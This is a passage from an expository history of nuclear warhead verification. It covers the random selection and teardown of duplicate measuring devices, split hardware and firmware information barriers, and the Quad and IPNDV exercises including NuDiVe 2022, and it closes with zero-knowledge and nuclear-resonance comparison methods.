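They also wrote that the Initiative had not solved equipment authentication, and recalled Field Test 34, a 1967 American exercise in which the organisers did cheat. In one case they altered equipment to show a lower purity than the material really had. Inspectors detected only about 4 percent of the cheating. Cliff and colleagues argue that even this could deter a host that had to cheat repeatedly, since the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts would be

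1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56.

This assumes that each attempt gives the inspector a fresh chance of noticing something, which a hidden switch in a measuring device does not.

Like MacArthur and colleagues, Cliff and colleagues recommend that the host build several copies so that the inspector can take some away to examine. The partners were designing the barrier with this in mind, and its low cost would make extra copies easier to afford.

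## Random selection and teardown of duplicate devices (2010 onward)

If the host builds several identical devices, the inspector can dismantle one at home while another measures the warhead component. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory turned this idea into a procedure. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) described the selection, and in 2012 MacArthur and colleagues combined it with joint development and on-site testing. START inspectors had already chosen among stored sets of neutron detectors, which they could take home after use. But a device that has measured a warhead component must stay with the host, so the inspector can examine only its duplicates.

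### The six steps

In the slides for their 2012 talk, MacArthur and colleagues reduce the conflict to one question, "Who gets it last?", and observe that both parties can't get it last. They propose that the host be the last to examine each copy in private, and that the inspector then choose among the copies.

| Step | Whom it reassures | Who holds the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The parties design the device together and share as much of the building and testing as they can | Both | Each keeps an identical reference copy |
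| 2. The host certifies several finished copies | Host | The host |
| 3. The inspector randomly picks one copy for the visit and one or more to take home | Inspector | The first stays at the host's site, the inspector takes the others, and the spares go under joint seal |
| 4. The inspector takes the chosen duplicates apart | Inspector | The inspector, at home |
| 5. The parties test the copy chosen for the visit | Inspector | Both parties watch over it at the host's site |
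| 6. The parties use it to measure the declared item | Neither, since this is the inspection itself | It remains with the host afterwards |

In step 2, the host's experts have unlimited time alone with each copy to look for transmitters and hidden memory. Whichever copy the inspector then picks for the measurement has already passed, and the inspector is never alone with it. The inspector is alone only with copies that have never measured anything secret and will never return to the site. When the inspector's experts dismantle these copies at home, they learn only about a design they already know. The host's certification therefore remains valid as long as the host guards the copies from certification until the measurement.

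The host can still tamper with copies during step 2, but it has to decide which ones to alter before it knows which one the inspector will use and which ones the inspector will dismantle.

The teardown can be finished after the measurement. In the 2010 version, the inspector validates the duplicates "at a later date", so a treaty would also need rules for what happens if the experts find an altered copy after the host has destroyed the item that passed the measurement.

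### The odds of an altered copy going unnoticed

The Los Alamos papers give no figures for the protection that random selection provides, but a simple model shows how it works. Suppose the host presents N copies and has altered d of them. The inspector picks one for the visit and tears down k of the others, and for the moment assume that a teardown always exposes an alteration. The chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and finds nothing wrong is

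P = (d / N) × C(N−d, k) / C(N−1, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first factor is the chance that the copy in use is an altered one. The second is the chance that all k duplicates come from the unaltered copies. With ten copies and three teardowns, the results are as follows:

| Copies altered | Inspector uses an altered copy and finds nothing | Inspector tears down an altered copy | Inspector does neither |
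|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% | 2.4% |

The host does best by altering two copies. It then succeeds about one time in seven and is caught more than half the time. If it alters only one of N copies, its chance of success is 1/N, which falls only if there are more copies. Dismantling more of them doesn't change that chance, but it does make the inspector more likely to catch the host. The chance of detection is k/N if the inspector dismantles k copies.

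The host also knows which copies it altered, an advantage the table leaves out. It can wait for the selection and present a false warhead component only if an altered copy will measure it, and a real one otherwise. It cannot avoid the risk that the inspector has already selected an altered copy to take away and examine. Random selection therefore deters cheating only if the host expects serious consequences when the inspector finds an altered copy.

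The host could instead build a hidden switch into every copy, which is the trick that *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examines. If all ten copies contain the switch, it no longer matters which ones the inspector picks. What matters is the chance q that one teardown recognises the switch. The cheat survives k teardowns with probability

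(1 − q)ᵏ.

If q, the chance that one teardown finds the cheat, is 0.5, the cheat has a 12.5 percent chance of surviving three teardowns. If q is 0.1, that chance is 73 percent, and the inspector would need 22 teardowns to bring it below 10 percent.

Even these figures are probably too favourable to the inspector, because they treat the teardowns as independent. The same experts would examine identical copies with the same tools, so if they missed a switch in the first copy, they would probably miss it in the third. If the results were perfectly correlated, the cheat would go undetected with probability 1 − q, however many copies the inspector took apart. It would then be better to use different methods on each copy, or to give the copies to separate teams.

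A host that thought q was about one half could do better still by altering only some of the copies. With ten copies and three independent teardowns, altering five would succeed about 23 percent of the time, while altering all ten would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

### What a teardown can find

According to *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), hardware authentication has traditionally meant physical inspection and destructive analysis. Inspectors have time for both in their own country, where experts can cut open chips, trace every connection and reverse-engineer the software. A host would not allow any of this beside its warheads.

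Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists three things that authentication should establish: that the parties assembled the system as designed, that it works as designed, and that it contains no hidden feature that would pass material inconsistent with the declaration. A teardown is best at establishing the first. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the simplest test, and potentially a very useful one, is to check whether the copy exactly matches the documented design. This would catch an extra memory chip or a changed line of code.

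The check would miss a secret function that was already in the agreed design, such as one present in a processor when it left its manufacturer, because the inspector's reference copy would contain it too. Joint development lets the inspector reject parts that nobody can fully explain, but the inspector still has to work out what each accepted part does. Brotz writes that many tools for such functional comparisons are still research topics or do not exist. The problem would be worse for AI chips, which contain billions of transistors.

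Brotz also suggests a way to measure how good the tools are. One organisation would produce modified versions of a trusted design, and another would try to tell them from unmodified ones. The share of modified versions that the second group recognised would be an estimate of q, at least for changes of that kind. The share of unmodified versions that it wrongly rejected would also matter, because if each teardown of an honest host's devices had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, three teardowns would produce at least one false alarm about 14 percent of the time.

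Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a December 2025 paper by Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues that applies "differential fuzz testing" to detecting tampering in sensor systems. In general, this technique involves running two versions of a program on the same large set of unusual or random inputs and comparing the outputs. It suits an inspector who has several copies of a device and can compare one with another. But it could miss a hidden switch with a long enough secret trigger, because random inputs would be very unlikely to include the trigger.

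### Custody after the selection

MacArthur and colleagues warned in 2010 that random selection is often seen as a panacea but is not an authentication technique by itself, because it only moves the inspector's examination to another place and time. The inspector gets better access to the duplicates but has to make sure that all the chosen copies stay unchanged after the selection. If the host can open the copy in the inspection room overnight and swap a circuit board, even a perfect teardown of its duplicate gives the inspector no assurance about the copy in the room.

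The host has to guard the measuring copy from certification onwards, because an inspector with access to it could make it leak information. The inspector has to watch the same copy from selection to measurement and protect the duplicates until they reach home. MacArthur and colleagues thought the inspector's task would be especially hard for large equipment in a host's facility many miles from the border. Since the seals that protect the copy are open to attack, the inspector can't be more confident in the measurement than in the seals.

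The host also has a custody worry, because it can't see what happens to a duplicate in the inspector's laboratory. An inspector trying to discredit the host could alter a duplicate and claim it arrived that way, and even an honest inspector could mistake damage in transit for tampering. The parties could guard against both by opening one of the jointly sealed spares together and checking it for the alleged change. This would work well if the host had altered every copy, but a clean spare would not clear a host accused of altering only one.

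A joint American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how quickly this sort of distrust can arise. The two countries played fictional states, Tachonia and Avalonia, that negotiated which measuring and sealing equipment to use (Hauck and Russell, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, 2016). The inspectors did not expect to explain their authentication tasks, but the hosts expected an equal say in them, partly because a mistake could wrongly brand the hosts as violators. According to passages quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors found the hosts' requests intrusive, and the inspectors' refusals made the hosts doubt their sincerity.

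The 2012 slides recommend that the parties share the access points on a device but not their procedures for checking it. This makes sense for an inspector, since a host that knew which chips the experts would cut open could put its changes elsewhere. But keeping the procedures secret makes a dispute over a teardown harder to settle, because the inspector would have to reveal the method to prove the finding.

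### On-site tests and the cost of copies

The joint test in step 5 is meant to catch problems that a teardown misses, such as a faulty detector. Inspectors can do little of this testing because the best test sources are kilograms of plutonium in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues thought it possible, "although not simple", to produce standards that the host owns and the inspector trusts, and the AVNG's four containers of oxide support this view. MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of the on-site tests a host might allow. Inspectors have to rely more on the teardown when these tests are weaker.

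Building many copies is also expensive. MacArthur and colleagues say that random selection, with the custody it requires, can be "cumbersome and expensive" if carried to extremes. They wanted more study of how much confidence each extra copy adds, and called the operational practicalities "not well understood". Building ten AVNGs for one visit would have been impractical, since each would have filled a room.

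The 2010 design was built from small modules so that the inspector could select modules instead of complete machines. It had six polyethylene slabs with small neutron detectors above a single germanium gamma-ray detector. The inspector could take a few slabs home without shipping a whole machine. The designers cared more about small size than simplicity, because an inspector can thoroughly study even a complicated item if it fits in a suitcase. They added that very small modules are easier to lose track of.

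Selecting modules changes the odds, however. Suppose the host makes 12 slabs, of which the inspector uses six and tears down three. If the software compares the slabs, one that gives odd readings will stand out, so the host has to alter all six in use. However many slabs the host alters, the chance that all six in use are altered and none of the three torn down are is below 1 percent. The single circuit board that decides whether the light is green lacks this protection, because the host can cheat by altering that board alone. It would make sense to produce many copies of the board, which is small and cheap, and only a few spare slabs.

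According to the 2012 slides, each equipment design should be specific to the host country, since rules on classified information and facility safety may differ. In a reciprocal treaty, the United States and Russia might therefore need two designs, and each country would have to certify one and authenticate the other.

### Splitting the hardware from the firmware

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have been working on another approach, in which each party supplies part of the same device. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, describe a barrier built around a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user sets up after manufacture by loading a file called firmware. The chip leaves out some of the microprocessor functions that a radiation measurement doesn't need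 and an attacker could exploit. The same hardware could also serve different kinds of detectors, so the parties would not have to work out separate certification and authentication procedures for each system.

The design keeps TRIS's division between a "red" side for secret data and a "black" side for the user. In a 2024 paper, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, divide the supply as follows:

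- The host provides the red hardware.
- The inspector provides the firmware that runs on it.
- Each party provides its own black side, and both black sides communicate with the red one.

Each party supplies the part that the other could use to do it the most harm. The host builds the hardware, where an inspector could hide a transmitter or memory chip. The inspector writes the firmware, where the host could most easily rig the calculation. With two black sides, an inspector can read the result from their own equipment instead of trusting a lamp that the host wired.

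Both parties still have something to check. The inspector's firmware processes a real warhead spectrum and could covertly leak information through the result it reports or the time it takes. The host therefore has to study the firmware before the visit, then confirm that the chip contains the same file. Confirming this takes an exact comparison, which is much easier than searching a foreign machine for transmitters.

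The inspector has the harder task of establishing that the host's hardware runs the firmware file faithfully. A host could build a board that follows the firmware during tests but ignores it when a trigger appears, or one that alters the detector signal before the firmware receives it. Random selection would help, since the host could make many boards and the inspector could take several home. The host would also have to design the trick around a program it did not write. If the inspector could revise the firmware before each visit, a board rigged for the old version might fail with the new one, although the host would need time to review every revision.

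### What the parties have tried

The only documented trial of random selection in a warhead exercise seems to be the British–Norwegian one of December 2010, which covered seals but not measuring devices. Seals are an easy case because they are cheap, small and nearly identical. The UK-Norway Initiative does not report any teardown of the leftover seals. It calls the management of equipment and data movement during the exercise "unsatisfactory", which is a concern because random selection depends on tracking every copy.

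The American–British work faced a similar problem but did not test this solution. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) says the 2011 exercise drew attention to the conflict between preserving the host's certification and the inspector's authentication. In 2013 the two countries began jointly designing a portal monitor, which detects small quantities of fissile material passing through a doorway. They intended to demonstrate it in a nuclear weapons facility and to learn whether both certification and authentication could be maintained from development through use. At a 2014 workshop on authentication, experts reviewed what had and hadn't worked in the exercises, and support grew for joint development, the first of the six steps.

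Sandia's divided barrier is newer. Polack, Brotz and colleagues gave a further talk on its development, *Progress Towards the Development of a Modular Reprogrammable Information Barrier*, in July 2024. There seems to be no published trial in which one country supplied the hardware and another the firmware.

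## The Quad partnership and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (2014–2026)

When inspectors come from several countries, the host has more parties to satisfy, and the inspectors also have to trust one another. Two groups of governments have worked on such inspections since 2014. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership consists of Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) is much larger. In a 2022 IPNDV exercise, the inspectors could not confirm that the host had dismantled a warhead without diverting any material, partly because of how both teams had handled the equipment.

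### Members and aims

NTI and the US State Department launched IPNDV in December 2014. Horner and Davenport (2016) reported in *Verification Partnership Coalesces* that a central aim was to find ways for states with and without nuclear weapons to work together on verification. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023) lists 28 participating countries, plus the European Union and the Vatican. The only nuclear-armed members on the list are the United States, Britain and France. China and Russia attended as observers in the first phase (2015–2017) but did not join the second (2018–2019).

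The first phase had three working groups, which covered monitoring objectives, on-site inspections and technical problems. Sweden and the United States chaired the technical group, according to NTI's *Fourth Plenary of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. In the third phase, which began in 2020, the partners tested their ideas on a fictional nuclear-armed country. They also listed information barriers among the subjects that the earlier phases had not covered well enough. American laboratories had been building these barriers since the early 1990s, but IPNDV still had work to do on how a multinational inspectorate would use one.

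The Quad started in 2015. In the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), Sweden told an NPT meeting that the partners were building on the UK–Norway Initiative and on earlier British–American exercises. They wanted to give other countries practical experience and saw their work as complementing IPNDV's.

### LETTERPRESS

The Quad held its main exercise, LETTERPRESS, in October 2017 at Honington, a former nuclear weapons base of the Royal Air Force. Smartt explains in *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* that the planners wanted a realistic, repeatable exercise, with objects that resembled warheads but revealed nothing about weapon design. The paper describes the seals and other custody equipment that the Quad's technology working group, one of five, might use.

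Hiroshima for Global Peace's *(10) Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions* records that the partners later called LETTERPRESS the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament. It dealt with nuclear weapon declarations, in which a host states what weapons it has, rather than dismantlement. Because the test objects were harmless, Norwegians and Swedes could take part fully. As in the UK–Norway exercises, an instrument that leaked information would not have harmed the host.

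### The NuDiVe exercises

France and Germany organised two Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises under IPNDV, both at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. In September 2019, more than 20 people from 11 countries spent a week there as hosts, inspectors or evaluators, mostly to try out procedures. The evaluators thought inspectors could reach their conclusions with less work, particularly less sealing, and asked for more flexibility.

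The second exercise, from 4 to 8 April 2022, included more advanced instruments. Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes a fictional state, Ipindovia, that had agreed to cut its warheads from 1,000 to 500. Inspectors from states with and without nuclear weapons came to check the dismantlement of one warhead. The organisers left out the high explosives and simulated the plutonium with californium-252 and barium-133, which gave the detectors a signal like that of about 50 grams of plutonium.

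Training took about a day and a half of the five days. Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification. Because of the pandemic, the teams had not met beforehand, and some members changed shortly before the exercise.

Institutions from three countries supplied and operated the main instruments:

| Instrument | Supplier | Use in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| TRIS, the template system | Sandia National Laboratories, United States | Confirm the warhead's identity before dismantlement, then record a template of the removed material |
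| Gamma-ray camera | Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Look for hidden radioactive material in the dismantlement room |
| Portal monitor | Federal Office for Radiation Protection, Germany | Detect plutonium on people and containers passing through the corridor |

A German company supplied a fourth device, an electronic seal that has a loop of optical fibre and records the time of every opening. The IAEA widely uses the same seal. Two people from each of the three institutions operated the instruments as formal members of the host team, so from the inspectors' standpoint the host operated everything. Tags on the equipment indicated that both sides had already authenticated it. The players assumed this had been done, as in the UK–Norway exercise of 2009.

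### How the teams were supposed to protect the equipment

Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains the detailed procedures, which applied IPNDV's ideas about trusted equipment. Between uses, the instruments stayed in sealed boxes in a room with cameras. Two inspectors and two hosts had to be present when anyone opened a box. A host read out the number on the seal and photographed its bar code and pattern of reflective particles, while one inspector gave instructions and the other kept a log. Each instrument also had its own numbered seal, and the host had to keep the instrument in the inspectors' sight after taking it out. If the seal on a box was broken, the teams could use a backup box or start a dispute procedure.

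TRIS kept Sandia's earlier checks on its software and templates, and also tested itself for tampering when the host switched it on. This self-test gives an inspector less assurance than the external scan of the case's welds that Sandia had designed for the first version, because a substitute machine could be built to report a pass.

The portal monitor's information barrier was much simpler. Its laptop could display sensitive measurements, so the host had to close the lid whenever the warhead or its nuclear material was within 30 metres. The inspectors then saw only a red light for gamma rays and a blue light for neutrons. They could test the lights with small sealed sources. Closing the lid doesn't stop the laptop from storing data, so this barrier protects the host only if the laptop never leaves the host's control.

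### A broken chain of custody

On the fourth day, TRIS confirmed that the warhead container matched its template, and the hosts dismantled the warhead out of the inspectors' sight. The nuclear material was now in a separate container, and the inspectors were supposed to attach the electronic seal to that container in the dismantlement room.

The hosts mistakenly believed that the only computer that could operate the seal was in the equipment room, where it had to stay connected to the cameras. They proposed moving the container there, and the one inspector present agreed without asking his team leader. Nobody had swept the room for radioactive material or sealed its possible exits. Video later showed a host leaning over the unsealed container while the inspector was busy with the seal. At one point six hosts surrounded the inspector.

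The only camera with a view of the container then stopped working. The inspectors reported that the picture was blank for more than 20 minutes, although the organisers say the wider camera trouble lasted a few minutes. A second inspector had arrived by then, but the team would not rely on what its two members had seen. It wrote that they might have been distracted, or even coerced or bribed.

The seal then became suspect. The hosts had connected it to an employee's personal laptop that no inspector had checked. When that laptop failed to show that the seal had closed properly, the technical staff brought in a second unchecked laptop, which showed that the seal was closed. The evaluators pointed out that the first laptop could have put malicious code into the seal, and that the second might have only displayed what that code sent it. Many IAEA inspectors trust this seal, but here the inspectors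 had no reason to trust the computers connected to it.

TRIS could not make up for the gap in the chain of custody. It had compared the warhead with an earlier template, but after the move it made a new template of the nuclear material in its new container. No measurement connected the two, so only the chain of custody showed that this material had come from the warhead. The inspectors also noted that the container stood on an unchecked cart during the new measurement, so undeclared material could have been attached to the cart.

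The hosts were confident that nobody could have diverted anything. The inspectors reasonably concluded that they could not confirm this, because doing so would have meant accepting the hosts' explanation in place of the evidence the procedures required.

The teams also made mistakes with other equipment:

- TRIS had almost shaken apart in transit, and Sandia's staff had to put it back together. In a real inspection, both sides would have had to repeat their checks after such a repair.
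- The inspectors didn't keep TRIS under continuous observation. The evaluators considered this far more serious than the possible diversion of one warhead's material, because a host that had altered TRIS could have faked every later dismantlement.
- The inspectors asked the hosts to copy data onto a storage device that they had brought themselves, and the hosts agreed. The organisers called this a serious breach, because it could have corrupted the computer's software. It could also have let the inspectors carry away data that the host had not approved.
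- The inspectors wanted a picture from the gamma-ray camera, so the teams declared its computer "authenticated" on the spot.

Despite all this, the inspectors said that TRIS, the gamma-ray camera and the electronic seal had made their work more efficient and given them more data. Their doubts were about custody and the hosts' conduct. But, as in the UK–Norway exercise of 2009, there was no rigged instrument for them to find.

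### What several inspecting states add

Under earlier arms control treaties, one state inspected at a time and decided for itself how much evidence was enough. In NuDiVe, the inspectors answered to a multinational body. After the inspectors reported their doubts, the hosts said they hoped the body would still find the verification satisfactory. A real treaty would need to say whether politicians or a committee could overrule inspectors who distrusted an instrument.

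A multinational inspectorate must also decide who authenticates the equipment. An inspector from Indonesia or Brazil, both IPNDV members, would have little reason to trust an American device merely because American experts had examined it. If the host is an American ally, the inspector might distrust the Americans as well as the host. Having a neutral country supply the equipment would help only if every inspecting state trusted that country.

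Separate examinations by several states could be an advantage, because experts with different tools would be less likely to miss the same hidden switch. Suppose that five states each dismantle a duplicate device, and that each has a 30 percent chance of recognising a switch. If their chances are independent, at least one will find it 83 percent of the time. However, if each state also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound device, an honest host will face at least one false accusation 23 percent of the time. The treaty could require two states to agree, which would cut false accusations to about 2 percent but also reduce the chance of finding a real switch to 47 percent. Separate examinations would also require the host to build more duplicates.

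With more inspecting states, more people could exploit a leak. It would be a much smaller problem for the United States to learn a detail of a British warhead than for a state without nuclear weapons to learn it. When certifying a device, the host therefore has to account for both the skill of the best analysts among the inspecting states and the harm that the least experienced state could do with leaked information. One state's inspectors might also tell the host how the team authenticates devices, which the Los Alamos scientists had advised inspectors to keep secret.

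### Practice among friendly states

As with the UK–Norway Initiative, sceptics argue that friendly partners make the dilemma too easy, so these exercises test procedures but not distrust. The states whose mutual suspicion makes verification necessary, above all Russia, China and the United States, have not taken part in these exercises together. Plant asked whether Britain had become a laboratory for disarmament or only for "the diplomacy of disarmament", and noted that Britain's actual reductions were unverified.

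The partners reply that countries need to develop verification before they negotiate a treaty that depends on it. In NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, the American official Alexandra Bell says more governments are coming to value this early work. Participants say working in a real radiation laboratory revealed problems they would not have found at a desk. Members of IPNDV wanted later exercises to include hostile conditions, which would answer part of the criticism.

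NTI's article says NuDiVe demonstrated that states with and without nuclear weapons could create a credible process, but it omits the inspectors' 2022 conclusion, which is better evidence for the partners' case. Two cooperative teams, with detailed instructions and no apparent intention to cheat, lost control of the equipment in a single day. If these problems first arose under a treaty, in a weapons plant, they would cause a diplomatic crisis. But the failure also supports the sceptics on authentication, because neither team had to establish that an instrument could be trusted. Organisers could test this in an exercise without any weapon secrets by secretly altering one of several devices and giving the inspectors time to examine them.

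### Where the two groups stand in 2026

It is unclear how active either group still is. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) dates the Quad's work to 2015–2019. But in 2021 the four governments described two continuing lines of work, on verification strategies and on technologies, and planned to combine the results, possibly in another exercise, by the NPT review conference cycle ending in 2025. The 2019 date may mark the end of the Quad's most visible period, or the governments may have carried out little of what they later planned.

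After NuDiVe, IPNDV's working groups met in Albuquerque in April 2023 and in Budapest that September, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace. In 2024, the UN General Assembly started a process to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on nuclear disarmament verification. Mayhew and colleagues expect the group to begin work in 2027. It could include Russia and China, but its members would still have to agree on whose equipment to examine and who may take it apart.

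## Measurements designed to need less trust in electronics (2014–2026)

Joint development and random selection are ways of checking that nobody has rigged an electronic device. Since 2014 several research groups have tried to design measurements that depend less on such checks. Some compare two objects without ever producing secret data, so there is nothing for an information barrier to hide. Others keep a barrier but build it from parts simple enough for both sides to check.

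The work grew out of frustration with conventional barriers. Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years nobody had demonstrated a barrier that satisfied both host and inspector. A Princeton-led paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) gives one reason. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which leaves every wire in place and escapes the usual imaging. Heat or age could trigger the sabotage during an inspection, after which the inspector may not examine the chip.

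### Zero-knowledge comparison

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads. They and two colleagues explained it with marbles in an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management paper. Alice has two cups, each holding the same secret number of marbles, X. She prepares two buckets with 100 − X marbles in each. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He learns that the cups held the same number of marbles, but not what X is.

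In the warhead version, a neutron beam passes through the object and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The host has already exposed the detectors to neutrons, without the inspector present, and this "preload" is the complement of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. Suppose there are three detectors, each of which would register 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the beam:

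| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through the reference warhead | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Genuine preload | 700 | 500 | 200 |
| **Total for the reference warhead** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons that pass through a hoax | 300 | 650 | 800 |
| **Total for the hoax with the genuine preload** | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| False preload, made to match the hoax | 700 | 350 | 200 |
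| **Total for the hoax with the false preload** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total for the reference with the false preload** | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine item gives 1,000 everywhere, which the inspector knew in advance. The hoax also gives 1,000 everywhere if the host can pair it with the false preload, so the inspector chooses which set of detectors goes with which item. Half the time, the hoax gets the genuine preload and the reference gets the false one, and both items give wrong totals. A host that cheats five times in a row has about a 3 percent chance of going undetected.

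Cheating can also expose the host's secrets. If the host presented an empty container with blank detectors, the totals would be 1,000 everywhere. But if the inspector put the blank detectors behind the reference warhead, they would show 300, 500 and 800, which is the secret image. If the host accidentally swapped the preloads for detectors 1 and 3, their totals would be 500 and 1,500, and the inspector would learn that the warhead blocks far more neutrons at one point than at the other. The 2014 paper suggests adding a fail-safe against such errors.

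The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything about the object either. If the host always loaded exactly 700 counts into detector 1, its total would vary by only about √300, or 17, because only the other 300 counts would be random. Detector 3's total would vary by about √800, or 28, and the inspector could use the difference to reconstruct the image. The host therefore preloads the detectors by irradiation, so that the preloaded counts follow a Poisson distribution, as the measured counts do. The sum of two Poisson counts is also Poisson, so every total varies by about √1,000, or 32, whatever the object.

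### The test with steel and aluminium cubes

The Princeton group chose detectors without electronics. Each is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of a superheated liquid. An energetic neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays until somebody recompresses the gel. The tubes don't respond to gamma rays. Bubbles from the preload look the same as bubbles from the measurement.

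In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. Seven preloaded tubes were placed behind it in a beam of 14 MeV neutrons, and the expected total was about 1,191 bubbles per tube. The p-value below is the probability that a genuine item would produce totals at least as uneven as those observed.

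| Object | p-value |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed left to right | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 0.013 |

The method worked well for large changes, but the last result was marginal. If the parties had agreed to reject only items with a p-value below 0.01, that hoax would have passed. A limit of 0.05 would have caught it but would also have rejected one genuine item in twenty. More neutrons or repeated tests would make it easier to tell hoaxes from genuine items. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Every preload was genuine, so the experiment did not test the random pairing.

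The group analysed the pairing mathematically instead. Suppose the host presents n items, one of which is the trusted reference and the rest hoaxes, and supplies false preloads for all the hoaxes. It escapes if the one genuine preload happens to go to the reference, or if the statistical test misses the mismatch. The chance of escape is

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β,

where β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch. With ten items and a β of 0.1, P is 19 percent. Three independent rounds reduce it to 0.7 percent. Repeating a measurement does not help against a hidden switch in an information barrier, but here each round gives the inspector a new random choice that the host cannot predict.

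A more serious weakness in the physics is that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of an element, and in some cases through different elements, in much the same way (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). A host could therefore replace weapon plutonium with a well-chosen substitute and still produce a matching image. Philippe and colleagues propose adding measurements at other neutron energies, where fissile materials behave differently.

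### Physical cryptography at MIT

Vavrek and colleagues tested a method that an MIT group had proposed in 2016 and that identifies isotopes directly. An electron beam striking metal produces X-rays with a continuous range of energies, which pass through the warhead. The nuclei of each isotope absorb X-rays at a few precise energies, so the beam comes out with fewer X-rays at those energies. The beam then hits an "encryption foil" that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. Nuclei in the foil absorb some of the remaining X-rays at those energies and re-emit them, and germanium detectors count the re-emitted ones. Lead shields the detectors from the warhead. In simplified form, the count rate at one of these energies is

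R = e^(−μD) × g(X),

where D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, μ is how strongly it absorbs, and g(X) depends on the thickness X of the foil. The inspector sees R but doesn't know X. A rate of 50 could come from a warhead that lets half the X-rays through to a foil that would give 100 without it, or from one that lets a quarter through to a foil that would give 200. If the parties measure a trusted warhead and a candidate with the same foil, equal rates indicate equal amounts of the isotope.

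The MIT team used depleted uranium plates between sheets of plastic to stand in for warheads, and lead of nearly the same mass per unit area for the hoaxes. The team compared each object with its template by dividing the difference in uranium signal by its uncertainty. The three comparisons with all-lead hoaxes gave 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations. A hoax with half the uranium replaced gave 4.6, and a genuine object measured again on another day gave 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm level of 3 sorted all five correctly, but the half-lead hoax would have passed at a level of 5, which the team suggests for parties that want very few false alarms.

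These plates were much thinner than a real warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per viewing direction for one uranium design and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design.

They say the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector keeps a spectrum with several peaks. Each peak gives an equation, and with enough of them an analyst might solve for the thickness of the warhead's uranium. They suggest putting extra plates of warhead material in the beam, so that the inspector can at best calculate the total for warhead and plates, which is only an upper limit for the warhead. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested a similar method with neutrons in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, and calculate that filters containing one or two kilograms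 of weapon plutonium would make such a limit useless to the inspector.

A host could put the right isotopes in the wrong shape, so inspectors want to measure from several directions, but they learn more about the object from each one. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, showed in simulations that 1,030 single-number readings with 1 percent noise were enough to reconstruct the layers of simple spheres. They assumed a perfectly symmetrical object with a known centre and left out the encryption foil. At Vavrek and colleagues' fastest estimate, 1,030 readings would also take more than ten days of beam time. This kind of analysis therefore poses little risk to an inspection that measures from a few directions, but a treaty should fix the number of readings in advance. The host could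 also use a different foil for each direction.

### CONFIDANTE

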